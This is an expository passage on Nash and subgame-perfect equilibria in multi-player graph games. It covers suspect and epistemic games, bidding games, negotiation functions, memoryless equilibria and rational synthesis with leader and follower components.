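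1. Eve proposes a joint action a at v.
2. Adam sees the proposal and chooses the next vertex v′ from those that some joint action leads to. He obeys Eve if he chooses δ(v, a).
3. The new position is (v′, P ∩ Susp(v, v′, a)).

Step 3 takes the intersection because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator, so a player who could have caused the first surprise but not the second is no longer a suspect. For example, suppose that between s and C's choice the token passes through one more vertex, where only B can press a button and the plan is not to press it. If the token then moves as if B had pressed it, the suspects shrink from {A, B} to {B}, and C can safely move to w_A.

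Since P never grows, it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect gets more from the vertices visited than from π. If no suspects remain, she wins because no single player could have produced that play.

Let π be the play vt^ω in the original three-player game. Eve proposes that A and B keep, and Adam moves to s, which leaves {A, B} as the suspects. If Eve proposes w_A, Adam obeys and A, who is still a suspect, wins. If she proposes w_B, the same happens with B. Eve loses either way, which confirms that π is not an equilibrium outcome. With visible actions, s would split into two vertices, one for each deviator. At each, Eve would face a single suspect and could propose the other player's win.

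The correspondence theorem covers all such games. *A play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if and only if Eve can propose joint actions that lead along π such that, wherever Adam first departs from π, she has a winning strategy from the resulting position.*

To see why, suppose that σ is an equilibrium with outcome π. Eve proposes the moves σ prescribes after each history of vertices. If player i remains a suspect forever, then i could have produced the whole play alone by deviating from σ, so i gets no more from it than from π. Conversely, suppose Eve has the required proposals and winning strategies, and let each player follow their own part of her proposals. If player i deviates, i could have caused every move of the resulting play and so remains a suspect throughout. Since Eve wins that play, i does not gain.

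Hidden actions cause no further trouble because Eve's proposals depend only on the vertices visited, and all players can see these.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the number of reachable positions in the suspect game is polynomial in the size of the original game, even though there are 2ⁿ sets of players. If Adam's first departure leaves k suspects, each of them must have had at least two actions at that vertex. The table that describes δ therefore has at least 2ᵏ entries for that vertex, and 2ᵏ is the number of subsets of the k suspects. The table itself can still be huge. If twenty devices can each transmit or wait, it has over a million entries for a single vertex.

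The classical objectives depend only on which vertices a play visits and which it visits infinitely often. For these objectives, Bouyer and colleagues show that every equilibrium outcome has an equivalent lasso whose stem and cycle each have at most |V|² steps. An algorithm can therefore guess a lasso that meets the payoff bounds and check that Eve wins after every departure from it.

Eve only has to consider suspects who lose on π, since the others cannot gain by deviating. The table gives the complexity of finding an equilibrium within payoff bounds (Bouyer and colleagues) and of finding one with at least k winners (Bhaduri). A Muller objective lists the sets of vertices that a winning play may visit infinitely often.

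| Objective | What Eve must do to these suspects | Payoff bounds | At least k winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Keep the token away from all their targets | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | Visit a bad vertex of each | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | Visit their targets only finitely often | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Co-Büchi | Visit bad vertices of each infinitely often | NP-complete | NP-complete |
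| Parity | Make the smallest recurring priority odd for each | Complete for P^NP with parallel queries | NP-hard, and in the same class |
| Muller | Violate each one's list | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Constrained existence is harder for parity objectives here than in turn-based games. The class in the table contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. Eve may have to defeat several parity objectives at once when the deviator is unknown, whereas a known deviator leaves her with an ordinary parity game.

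The construction also works when each player has several objectives. Suppose every player has a ranked list of Büchi objectives. If players care only about the highest-ranked objective they achieve, constrained existence still takes polynomial time. If they want to achieve as many objectives as possible, the problem is NP-complete.

Asking for many winners is one way to rule out poor equilibria. Bhaduri also considers Pareto-optimal equilibria, where no play of the game, in equilibrium or not, satisfies all the same winners and someone else as well. For reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, the paper states that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, and possible in polynomial time with an NP solver. Neither proof is sound:

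- The hardness proof uses games in which one player owns every vertex and always wins. Every play is then an equilibrium outcome, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium always exists and there is nothing to decide.
- The algorithm finds the largest number of winners in any equilibrium and checks whether some play has more. Suppose that A alone wins one play, B and C win another, and only the first is an equilibrium outcome. It is Pareto-optimal, since no play satisfies A and someone else, but the algorithm rejects it because two is more than one.

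Some of the results can be repaired. For safety and co-Büchi objectives, an algorithm can guess an equilibrium and then check, for each loser, whether some play satisfies that player's objective and those of all the winners. This check takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. For Büchi objectives, Bhaduri's polynomial-time bound holds if the algorithm compares the sets of winners rather than the number of winners.

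For reachability, matching pennies gives a correct hardness proof. The proof uses the game from the previous section in which an indifferent player chooses truth values and each clause has a player. Before that game starts, each clause player in turn plays a round of matching pennies against an extra player. One result of the round sends the token to a sink where the clause player wins, and the extra player wins only if the token gets past all the sinks. An equilibrium then exists only if all the clause players win the main game, which requires the formula to be satisfiable. Everyone wins in such an equilibrium, so it is Pareto-optimal.

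### Public signals

In the suspect game, players may not know who deviated, but they always know where the token is. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) removes this assumption. After each joint action, all players receive the same signal, which may reveal little about the new vertex. In a wireless network, for instance, a device might learn the total load but not how much each other device is sending. Players remember the signals and their own actions. The earlier model is the special case where the signal is the vertex itself.

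One of Bouyer's examples has three players, and the signal after the first step is yellow if everyone follows the plan. A deviation by player 1 and a deviation by player 3 lead to different vertices, but both turn the signal green. Player 2 then knows that someone deviated but not who, and has to use the same action in both cases. Whichever of players 1 and 3 followed the plan knows that the other deviated, and can choose an action depending on who deviated to help player 2 punish them. Player 2 also has a deviation that leaves the signal yellow. The other two don't notice it and carry on as planned, so the plan has to make this deviation unprofitable.

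Bouyer handles such games with a larger game between Eve and Adam, the epistemic game. A position records, for each player i, the set of vertices where the token could be if i had deviated. It also records where the token is if nobody has. Eve proposes a joint action for every one of these possibilities. Her proposal must give a player the same action in all possibilities except those where that player is the deviator, since a loyal player cannot tell them apart. Adam then chooses a signal that at most one deviator could have produced, and the sets change accordingly. Bouyer proves that the original game has an equilibrium with payoffs p if and only if Eve can ensure two things:

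- the play without deviations gives exactly p;
- no deviator i ever gets more than pᵢ.

The epistemic game can be exponentially larger than the original because it tracks sets of vertices. If the signals determine everyone's payoff, an algorithm can solve the constrained existence problem in exponential space for parity and mean-payoff objectives. The problem is EXPTIME-hard even with two players and Büchi objectives.

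If the signals do not determine the payoffs, the problem can become undecidable. Bouyer proves this for two players with mean payoffs that each player can work out only by combining the signals with their own past actions. In the proof, the signals give player 1 no useful information about the position, and player 1's payoff is always 0. Finding an equilibrium that keeps player 2's payoff below 0 then amounts to finding a winning strategy for a blind player in a mean-payoff game, which no algorithm can do in general.

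Different signals for different players also make the problem undecidable. Suppose players 1 and 2 have the same goal but receive different signals, and player 3 has the opposite goal. Players 1 and 2 win in some equilibrium exactly when they have strategies that together defeat every strategy of player 3. No algorithm can decide this in general, even if the goal is to reach a target. Adding a round of matching pennies extends the result to whether any equilibrium exists.

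These results rule out a general algorithm, but private information does not always make agreements harder to enforce. In the game with A, B and C, telling C alone who switched would be enough to enforce the agreement.

### Auctions for the next move

Pure equilibria can still exist when players choose simultaneously. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) studies games in which an auction decides who moves the token. Every player has a budget of whole coins, and all bid at the same time. The highest bidder moves the token and pays the bid to the other players in equal shares, so the total number of coins never changes. Each vertex has a fixed order of players for breaking ties and another for handing out coins that do not divide evenly.

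Avni and Murra prove that these games are determined for Muller objectives, which include parity objectives. This means that for any split of the players into two coalitions, and any given vertex and budgets, one coalition has a winning strategy. The main step is to show that in a single auction, one of the coalitions always has a joint bid that keeps it in a winning position whatever the other bids. That coalition could announce its bid in advance, whereas a player who announces a choice in matching pennies loses.

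The tie-breaking rule is essential because a cycle in who beats whom can leave both coalitions without a winning strategy. A fixed order prevents such cycles. Suppose that players 1 and 2 face players 3 and 4, everyone has one coin, and the coalition that wins the first auction wins the game. If 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 in ties, each coalition wants to know which of its opponents will bid before it chooses its own bidder. Neither coalition has a winning strategy, as in matching pennies.

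Avni and Murra use determinacy to show that a pure Nash equilibrium always exists for Muller objectives. A player who can win against everyone else from the current position does so. Any other player makes the highest bid that would lead to such a position if that bid won the auction, or bids 0 if no bid would. If someone deviates, the others form a coalition to punish that player. The players see all bids, so they know whom to punish. Even with secret bids, they could usually work it out from the budgets, because only the auction winner's budget falls, and it falls by the winning bid. If that bid is not the one planned for the winner, the winner deviated. If it is, but someone else was expected to win, the expected winner must have bid too little.

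Deciding which coalition wins is harder with more than two players. The two-player problem is in both NP and co-NP for parity objectives, even if the budgets are large numbers written in binary, but with more players it is PSPACE-hard, even for reachability and small budgets. One reason is that a coalition's strength depends on how its coins are distributed. In one example, player 1 has three of the eleven coins and needs to win one of two auctions against players 2 and 3. If the opponents have four coins each, player 2 can win the first auction by bidding 4, which leaves player 3 with six coins against player 1's five, enough to win the second. If player 2 has all eight of the opponents' coins, player 1 can win one of the auctions.

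Avni and Murra also show that mean-payoff bidding games between two coalitions have a value, which is an average payoff that one coalition can guarantee and the other can prevent it from exceeding. It remains open whether mean-payoff bidding games always have a Nash equilibrium when every player has their own payoff.

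## Deviations after every history: subgame-perfect equilibria

Profile 7 of the seven-vertex game is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1). It depends on player 1's threat to move to v₄ if player 2 moves to v₁. Once at v₁, player 1 would get 0 by carrying out the threat and 2 by moving to v₃, so a player 1 who can still choose would do better to choose v₃. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible.

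Brice gives the example of a car park whose entrance is too narrow for two cars. A protocol tells the cars to take turns, and if one goes out of turn, all the others stop for good. Nobody gains by going out of turn, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers also want to get home, so they have a reason not to carry out the threat.

Whether this matters depends on who controls the components after a deviation. A program that nobody can change will carry out its threat even when doing so harms its owner. If the owners can override their components, as drivers can, they will drop a threat that harms them too much.

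### Equilibrium in every subgame

Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium in 1965. For a history hv, the subgame after hv has the same arena, starts at v, and gives player i the payoff payᵢ(hρ) for each play ρ from v. A strategy σᵢ becomes σᵢ|ₕ in the subgame, where σᵢ|ₕ(h′) = σᵢ(hh′). A profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) if, for every history hv from v₀, the profile σ|ₕ is a Nash equilibrium in the subgame after hv.

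The definition covers every history, including v₀ alone, so every SPE is a Nash equilibrium. We still change only one player's strategy at a time, but we also do so after histories that arise only if several players have already deviated.

In the seven-vertex game, the players have choices in only three subgames:

- After v₀v₁, player 1 must choose v₃, which rules out profiles 3, 4, 7 and 8.
- After v₀v₂, player 1 gets 1 either way, so both choices are acceptable.
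- At v₀, player 2 gets 2 by moving to v₁ if player 1 continues to v₃, and 1 by moving to v₂. This rules out profiles 5 and 6.

Only profiles 1 and 2 remain, and both have the outcome with payoffs (2, 2).

### Backward induction and its limits

This procedure works on every finite tree if we start at the leaves. We take a vertex whose successors we have already solved, let its owner choose the successor that gives them the best payoff, and record the resulting payoffs for all players. Once we have solved the root, we have an SPE. Kuhn proved in 1953 that every game on a finite tree has one.

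The result is an SPE because no player can gain in any subgame, even by changing several choices. After the last changed choice on the new play, the player follows the original strategy, so restoring the original choice there does not lower the payoff. Undoing the other changes in the same way, from last to first, gives back the original play, so its payoff is at least as high as that of the new play.

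Both parts of this argument fail for infinite plays. There may be no last choice to start from, and a deviation may change infinitely many choices, so there is no last change to undo.

The mean-payoff game with vertices x and y from the section on threats (v₀ and v₁ in Bruyère's notation) shows what can go wrong. Player 1 can leave at x for payoffs (1, 1), player 2 can leave at y for (2, 2), and cycling between x and y forever gives (0, 3).

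Suppose we add a deadline, and the payoffs are (0, 3) if neither player has left by then. At the last visit to x, player 1 leaves, since 1 is better than 0. Player 2 foresees this and leaves at the visit to y just before it, since 2 is better than 1. Player 1 therefore does better by moving to y at every earlier visit to x. The solution gives (2, 2) however late the deadline is, but it depends on what player 1 would do at the last visit to x, and without a deadline there is no last visit.

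The game without a deadline has no SPE. Suppose σ were one, and consider any history that ends at y. The token cannot cycle forever from there, because player 1 would get 0 and could get 1 by leaving. Player 1 cannot be the one who leaves either, because player 2 would get 1 and could have got 2 by leaving at once. So player 2 eventually leaves. Since this holds after every history that ends at y, player 1 always gets 2 by moving from x to y and only 1 by leaving, and so never leaves. But then player 2 can get 3 by always moving back to x, which contradicts σ being an SPE.

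### Punishers with requirements of their own

For Nash equilibria, λ(v) was the lowest payoff to which the punishing coalition could hold the owner of v, regardless of its members' own payoffs. In an SPE, the members also need a reason to carry out the punishment. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2022) captures this by letting the players raise their demands in rounds.

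A requirement function λ gives each vertex the least payoff that its owner will accept from there on. Brice and colleagues use it to restrict plays and punishments:

- A play is λ-consistent if, at every vertex v on it, the owner of v gets at least λ(v) from there on.
- A coalition strategy σ₋ᵢ is λ-rational if player i has some strategy σᵢ such that, after every history player i can bring about against σ₋ᵢ, the play is λ-consistent if everyone follows (σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) from then on.

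The negotiation function turns λ into a new requirement function. At a vertex v of player i,

Nego(λ)(v) = inf over λ-rational σ₋ᵢ of ( sup over σᵢ of payᵢ(⟨σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩ᵥ) ),

with the value +∞ if the coalition has no λ-rational strategy.

We start with λ₀, which is −∞ everywhere. Every coalition strategy is λ₀-rational, so the formula for λ₁ = Nego(λ₀) is the one for Nash equilibria. Higher requirements leave the coalition with fewer rational strategies, which can raise the requirements further but never lower them. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, the negotiation function has a least fixed point λ*, the smallest requirement function that it leaves unchanged.

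The characterisation of SPEs has the same form as the one for Nash equilibria. *If payoffs are prefix-independent and the infimum is attained whenever the coalition has a λ-rational strategy, a play is the outcome of an SPE if and only if it is λ\*-consistent.* Parity and mean-payoff games satisfy both conditions.

In the seven-vertex game, λ₁ is 1 at v₀, 2 at v₁ and 1 at v₂. In the second round, player 1 can no longer punish player 2 by moving from v₁ to v₄, because player 1 requires 2 at v₁. Player 2 can therefore secure 2 at v₀, so λ₂(v₀) = 2. The values do not change in later rounds, and v₀v₁v₃^ω is the only λ*-consistent play from v₀.

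*Every SPE outcome is λ\*-consistent.* Given an SPE σ, let λ(v) be the infimum of the payoffs that the owner of v gets from σ in subgames starting at v. Every play that σ prescribes after some history is then λ-consistent, so the other players' strategies are λ-rational. The owner cannot improve on σ in any of these subgames, so another round does not raise λ(v). λ is therefore a fixed point, and λ* is at most λ.

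*Every λ\*-consistent play is an SPE outcome.* The players follow the play, and if player i leaves it, the others switch to the λ\*-rational strategy that is worst for i. This strategy always comes with a λ\*-consistent plan for how the play should continue. If another player j departs from that plan, the others punish j instead. If player i makes a further move that reduces what i can secure, the others switch to a harsher punishment. Without this switch, i could deviate profitably in that subgame by recovering some of what the mistake had lost. While punishing i, the others can make only finitely many such switches, because each lowers a bound that takes finitely many values.

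Brice traces the idea to two lines of work. In 2017, János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski gave a similar characterisation for games with finitely many possible payoffs. Their procedure is not an algorithm, because it can take infinitely many rounds, each requiring the solution of infinitely many games. In 2019, van den Bogaard, Brihaye and colleagues studied players who want to reach a target quickly. They labelled each vertex with the number of steps within which its owner can insist on reaching the target, then updated the labels in rounds, because a player may find a quicker way to the target when the opponents have their own requirements to meet. Neither group defined the negotiation function explicitly, which made its fixed points harder to study without going through the rounds.

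### Four rounds without agreement

We can compute one round by hand using a game between two players, Prover and Challenger, which Brice and colleagues adapt from Flesch and Predtetchinski. In the game for finding Nego(λ)(v) for player i, Prover first proposes a λ-consistent play from v. Challenger either accepts it or makes player i take a different edge at one of i's vertices, after which Prover proposes a new play from the vertex reached. Prover tries to minimize player i's payoff, and Challenger tries to maximize it. If Prover has no play to propose, the value is +∞.

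In the game with x and y, this gives the following requirements.

| Round | λ(x) | λ(y) | λ-consistent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ | All |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Player 1 leaves before the token has visited y, or player 2 leaves |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Player 2 leaves |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | None from x or y |
| 4 | +∞ | +∞ | None from x or y |

**Round 1.** These are the requirements for Nash equilibria from the section on threats.

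In round 2, Prover can propose at x that player 1 leave, but Challenger moves the token to y instead. From there, every λ₁-consistent play ends with player 2 leaving, so player 1 gets 2. At y, Prover proposes that player 2 leave. If Challenger moves to x, Prover proposes that player 1 leave at once, which gives player 2 only 1, so λ₂(y) remains 2.

In round 3, player 1 now requires 2 at x, so Prover can no longer propose that player 1 leave. Whenever Prover proposes that player 2 leave, Challenger moves the token back to x, so the token cycles forever and player 2 gets 3. The value at x stays at 2, because Prover can propose that player 2 leave and player 1 has no better option.

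In round 4, Prover has no play to propose from either vertex, because only endless cycling gives player 2 a payoff of 3, and it gives player 1 nothing. Both values therefore become +∞, which confirms that the game has no SPE.

In this computation, Bruyère's survey goes straight from (2, 2) to (+∞, +∞). The original paper has a round in between, in which λ(y) rises to 3, and the calculation above agrees with the original paper.

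The rounds do not always end. In another game from Brice and colleagues, the coalition punishes the owner of a vertex a by mixing two cycles. The first cycle gives 1 to the owner of a and 0 to the owner of another vertex b, and the second gives 2 to both. The coalition would prefer to use only the first, but it must give the owner of b at least λₙ(b), so it uses the second for a share λₙ(b)/2 of the time. This gives λₙ₊₁(a) = 1 + λₙ(b)/2. The two vertices are in symmetrical positions, so the requirements at both are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 but never reaching it.

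### When an SPE exists

Ummels proved in 2006 that a finite-memory SPE always exists when finite automata can express the players' objectives. Bruyère notes that SPEs also exist for all yes-or-no Borel objectives and for bounded continuous payoffs, such as discounted sums. A payoff is continuous if plays that share a long enough prefix have nearly equal payoffs.

Payoffs with finitely many values may also jump in the limit, as long as all players' payoffs can jump only in the same direction. The game with x and y violates this condition. As the players wait longer before one of them leaves, the play approaches the play that cycles forever. In the limit, player 1's payoff falls from at least 1 to 0, while player 2's rises from at most 2 to 3.

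An ε-SPE allows small gains from deviating: it is a profile that is an ε-Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The game has no ε-SPE in pure strategies for any ε below 1, because every deviation in the proof that it has no SPE gains a full point. According to *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (2009), Solan and Vieille found in 2003 that approximate SPEs can fail to exist. The 2009 paper proves that approximate SPEs do exist if payoffs are bounded and cannot jump upwards in the limit.

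Randomisation does help in this game. Suppose player 2 leaves with probability 1/10 at each visit to y, and player 1 leaves with probability 1/1000 at each visit to x. Someone eventually leaves with probability 1, and the chance that it is player 1 is below 1%, whether play starts at x or y. Each player's expected payoff is therefore above 1.99. Neither can get more than 2 by deviating, so this is an ε-SPE for ε = 0.01.

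### The cost of finding one

Since the rounds may never end, an algorithm for mean-payoff games needs another way to find a fixed point. Brice and colleagues show that the negotiation function consists of finitely many linear pieces, so one can compute λ* directly. This proved that constrained existence is decidable for SPEs in these games, which had been an open question, but the algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

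Brice later found a more efficient approach, which guesses a requirement function λ and checks that λ is a fixed point and that some λ-consistent play meets the payoff bounds. The guessed λ need not be the least fixed point, λ*, because a play that meets higher requirements also meets those of λ*. Brice proves that constrained existence is NP-complete for mean payoff, as it is for Nash equilibria.

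*On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) had already proved the same bound for parity objectives. The best earlier algorithm took exponential time. For parity, λ takes only the values 0 and 1 after the first round, so it can change in at most |V| further rounds. But a single round can be hard, since checking whether a given requirement function is a fixed point is already NP-complete. The fast algorithms for zero-sum parity games therefore make only the first round easy. If both the number of players and the number of priorities are fixed, one can compute λ* in polynomial time. Deciding whether some SPE has an outcome that satisfies a given LTL formula is PSPACE-complete.

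| Objective or payoff | Does an SPE always exist? | Constrained existence |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and safety | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Steps to a target | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Co-Büchi and parity | Yes | NP-complete |
| Mean payoff | No | NP-complete |
| Energy | Yes | Undecidable |
| Discounted sum | Yes | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |

Reachability is harder than parity here, although it looks simpler, because it is not prefix-independent. What the remaining players can demand depends on which players have already reached a target. For a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to track this set of players along one play, where it changes at most n times. An SPE has to prescribe stable behaviour after every history, and different histories can produce up to 2ⁿ different sets.

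### Punishments that end

Subgame perfection does not rule out every punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff. In a mean-payoff game from Brice and colleagues, each of two players owns one vertex and can either stay there or pass the token to the other. Each step of staying gives 0 to the player who stays and 1 to the other, while passing the token gives both 2. Suppose the players agree on a play in which they sometimes stay and both average at least 1. If player 1 deviates, player 2 could respond by staying forever, limiting player 1's average to 1. But player 2 would then average 0, so this threat is not credible.

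Player 2 can instead stay until player 1's average so far is close to 1, and then return to the agreed play. A finite punishment does not change player 2's long-run average, so player 2 gains nothing by skipping it. If player 1 deviates again, player 2 brings player 1's average even closer to 1 before returning. Player 1's long-run average is therefore the agreed one if it deviates finitely often, and at most 1 if it deviates infinitely often.

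In this way, every play that gives both players an average of at least 1 is the outcome of some SPE. Some of these equilibria need unlimited memory, because later punishments must be longer to have the same effect on the average.

### Weak equilibria

In *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015) weaken the SPE by limiting the deviations a profile must resist. A strategy σ′ᵢ has a deviation step at a history if the play it produces against σ₋ᵢ passes through that history and σ′ᵢ chooses a different move from σᵢ there. In a weak SPE, no player can gain in any subgame by a deviation with finitely many deviation steps. In a very weak SPE, no player can gain in any subgame by changing only the first move.

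The two notions coincide because one can undo finitely many changes from last to first, as in backward induction. Checking single-move deviations is therefore enough to show that a profile is a weak SPE. When the tree is finite or the payoffs are continuous, every weak SPE is also an SPE. Brihaye and colleagues use this to show that games in which players want to reach a target quickly always have a finite-memory SPE, and to compute one.

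The game with x and y has a weak SPE even though it has no SPE. Suppose that player 1 always moves to y and player 2 always leaves. Player 1 gets 2 and would get only 1 by leaving. If player 2 moves back to x any finite number of times and then leaves, the payoff is still 2. Player 2 can gain only by moving back every time.

A weak SPE is a reasonable aim if deviations are temporary faults, after which a component returns to its program. It gives less assurance against a component whose owner can permanently replace the program.

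### Equilibria without memory

An SPE prescribes moves after infinitely many histories, so simple strategies are valuable. In July 2026, Alluwaym and colleagues proved that a memoryless SPE exists whenever the players may randomise and each has a reachability objective, a safety objective or a parity objective with priorities 0, 1 and 2, which covers Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. Their proof also applies to Muller objectives in which, for each winning set of vertices, either all its subsets or all its supersets are also winning.

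The construction takes polynomial time and resembles backward induction, but it starts from parts of the graph that the token cannot leave:

1. Choose such a part, in which the token can get from any vertex to any other, and let all players there choose their moves at random.
2. If a player would then lose but could win by restricting their own moves, fix those moves and look again for a part that the token cannot leave. Otherwise this part is solved.
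3. Work backwards from the solved vertices. A player who can move to a vertex from which they win does so. If moving to a solved vertex would make them lose and they have another option, delete that edge.
4. Deleting edges can create new parts that the token cannot leave, which the algorithm treats in the same way.

A six-player example shows why players may need to randomise. Players a, b, c, d, e and f stand in a circle in this order, and whoever has the token passes it to a neighbour. Each player's neighbourhood is that player and the two next to them. Players a, c and e want the token to leave their neighbourhoods, while b, d and f want it to stay in theirs.

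Suppose that all six use pure memoryless strategies and that the profile is a Nash equilibrium from every vertex. Up to symmetry, there are two cases.

**a, c and e all pass in the same direction.** Say a passes to b, c to d and e to f. Then b must pass back to a, since c would send the token on to d, outside b's neighbourhood. Likewise, d passes back to c and f to e. A token that starts at a then moves between a and b forever, so a loses. But if a passed to f instead, the token would go on to e and a would win.

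**Two of them pass to the same player.** Say a and c both pass to b, and e passes to f. Then f must pass back to e. There are two possibilities for d:

- If d passes to c, the token moves between e and f when it starts at e, so e loses. Passing to d instead would take it to c, and e would win.
- If d passes to e, both a and c could win by passing away from b. One of them loses from their own vertex under the current profile, because b passes the token back either to a or to c. That player gains by changing direction.

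Therefore, no such profile is an equilibrium from every vertex. To extend the result to SPEs, Alluwaym and colleagues add a starting vertex from which the token can move to any of the six players' vertices. A memoryless SPE would have to be an equilibrium from each of those vertices.

If everyone tosses a fair coin instead, the token visits all six players with probability 1, so a, c and e win. Players b, d and f lose, and none of them can avoid losing alone, because their neighbours will eventually pass the token out of the neighbourhood. If the only edge from each target and each unsafe vertex leads back to itself, the players do not need to randomise.

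For more complicated objectives, even randomised memoryless strategies may not be enough. In another example, player 1 repeatedly chooses a or b and player 2 chooses c or d. If each player sticks to one choice, player 1 wins with a and c or with b and d, and player 2 wins otherwise. If only one of them keeps switching, that player loses, and if both do, both lose. Whatever memoryless strategies they use, a losing player can win by sticking to the right choice. This argument rules out only memoryless equilibria. Equilibria with memory always exist here, although Alluwaym and colleagues word their theorem as if such games might have no Nash equilibrium. It remains open whether games with only reachability objectives, or only safety objectives, always have pure memoryless equilibria.

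### Rational play after an irrational move

If all players follow an SPE, play never leaves its outcome. A history off that outcome is therefore evidence that a player has made a mistake, has different aims from those in the model, or has stopped following the strategy altogether. Yet under the definition, every subgame is evaluated as if all players, including the one who deviated, will follow their strategies from then on.

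This assumption is harmless in the seven-vertex game. At v₁, player 1 gets 2 from v₃ and 0 from v₄, whatever the reason for player 2's move. No later choice by player 2 can change these payoffs, so player 1 does not need to predict player 2's behavior.

The temporary punishments are more vulnerable. Player 2 gets 0 per step while punishing player 1. This does not affect player 2's long-run average if player 1 eventually stops deviating, but if player 1 never stops, the ever longer punishments can repeatedly push that average towards 0. The profile is still an SPE, because even after a thousand deviations the definition evaluates player 2's strategy as if player 1 will not deviate again. The definition of λ-rational punishments contains the same assumption, since the punishers are sure to meet their requirements only if player i eventually returns to σᵢ.

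The assumption is plausible if deviations come from temporary faults and the model describes the components' goals correctly. If a component may be permanently broken or have unknown goals, a designer should also check what the other components get when it never returns to its strategy. The designer can analyse this worst case with the older theory of zero-sum games.

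## Designing one component against self-interested others

So far, any player might deviate. A designer who builds only one component can fix that component's strategy, but the other components remain free to choose. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The component under design is the leader, player 0, which announces its strategy σ₀ at the start. The other players are followers, who know σ₀ and respond in their own interest.

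A profile that contains σ₀ is a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium if no follower can gain by unilaterally changing strategy. The leader may still be able to gain by deviating from σ₀. With a single follower, such a profile consists of σ₀ and a best response to it.

### What a binding announcement achieves

Bruyère gives a small example with one follower. We rename the vertices here. Play starts at s, where the follower can move to *out* or m. The leader owns m and can move from there to *take* or *share*. The (leader, follower) payoffs are (0, 1) at *out*, (2, 0) at *take* and (1, 1) at *share*.

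If the leader announces *share*, the follower gets 1 from either move, so both are best responses. A cooperative follower moves to m, which gives the leader 1, and an adversarial one moves to *out*, which gives the leader 0. Announcing *take* is no better, because the follower then prefers *out*.

If the payoffs at *share* are changed to (1, 2), the leader is sure to get 1 by announcing *share*, because the follower's only best response is to move to m. Yet the game's only Nash equilibrium combines *take* with *out* and gives the leader 0. The profile with m and *share* is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could gain by switching to *take*.

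The leader must be held to the announcement because, once the token is at m, the leader would rather switch and get 2 than get 1. A follower who expects the switch stays out, and the leader gets nothing. The leader therefore does better by giving up the freedom to choose later. A program in read-only memory that the followers can inspect is a binding announcement in this sense, but a company's promise is not binding if the company can update the program overnight.

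In the seven-vertex game, if player 1 leads and announces the move from v₁ to v₃, player 2's only best response is to move to v₁, and both get 2. The announcement removes the poor equilibria, with payoffs (1, 1), because they depend on the threat of v₄, which player 1 has given up.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative followers

Several equilibria may be possible after the announcement, and the leader may do well in some of them and badly in others. Researchers have therefore defined two synthesis problems. For a payoff bound μ, they are:

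- **Cooperative rational synthesis.** Is there a strategy σ₀ such that *some* 0-fixed Nash equilibrium with σ₀ gives the leader at least μ?
- **Non-cooperative rational synthesis.** Is there a strategy σ₀ such that *every* 0-fixed Nash equilibrium with σ₀ gives the leader at least μ?

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced the cooperative version in *Rational Synthesis* (2009). It produces a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for every other component. They compare it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a desired result. Here the system's strategy sets the rules for the other components.

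One example is a file-sharing network with two agents. In each step, each agent decides whether to upload and whether to try to download, and it can download only while the other uploads. Both want to download infinitely often, and neither cares about uploading. Agent 0 has no winning strategy, since a hostile agent 1 would never upload. But agent 0 can announce that it will always try to download, will upload in the first step, and will then copy agent 1's previous choice about uploading. Agent 1 can now download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often, which lets agent 0 achieve its goal too.

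If neither agent leads, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever uploads. Announcing the strategy rules out this equilibrium, because agent 1 can then gain by starting to upload. Every best response to the announced strategy achieves both agents' goals, so the strategy also solves the non-cooperative problem.

Cooperation is a reasonable assumption if the designer can suggest strategies and the followers have reason to expect each other to adopt them. Fisman and colleagues mention published standards, such as those of the IEEE, as an example. A programmer who implements a standard usually assumes that the other programs implement it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer gains nothing by departing from it.

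Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, argue that it is often too optimistic to assume the followers will adopt the equilibrium the designer suggests. They may choose another equilibrium that is just as good for them, and sometimes the designer has no way to send them a suggestion. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi therefore introduced the non-cooperative version, whose output is a strategy for the leader alone. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) makes the same objection to the cooperative version.

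In the non-cooperative version, a follower who gets the same payoff from every play has no reason to prefer any strategy, so the leader has to cope with all of them. This removes the problem of permanent sunshine from the first section, because a dam that leads must meet its requirement in all weather, even if the weather is an indifferent player. But the other followers still respond as if they knew the forecast, because each strategy in an equilibrium is a best response to all the others.

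Small differences in payoff can also decide the result. In the game with *take* and *share*, the leader can guarantee 1 if *share* gives the follower slightly more than *out*, but only 0 if the two give the follower the same payoff, so a careful designer leaves a margin for errors in the model. With the payoffs (1, 2), the announcement works even against a follower who might accept any payoff less than 1 below the best available.

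### Finding a strategy for the leader

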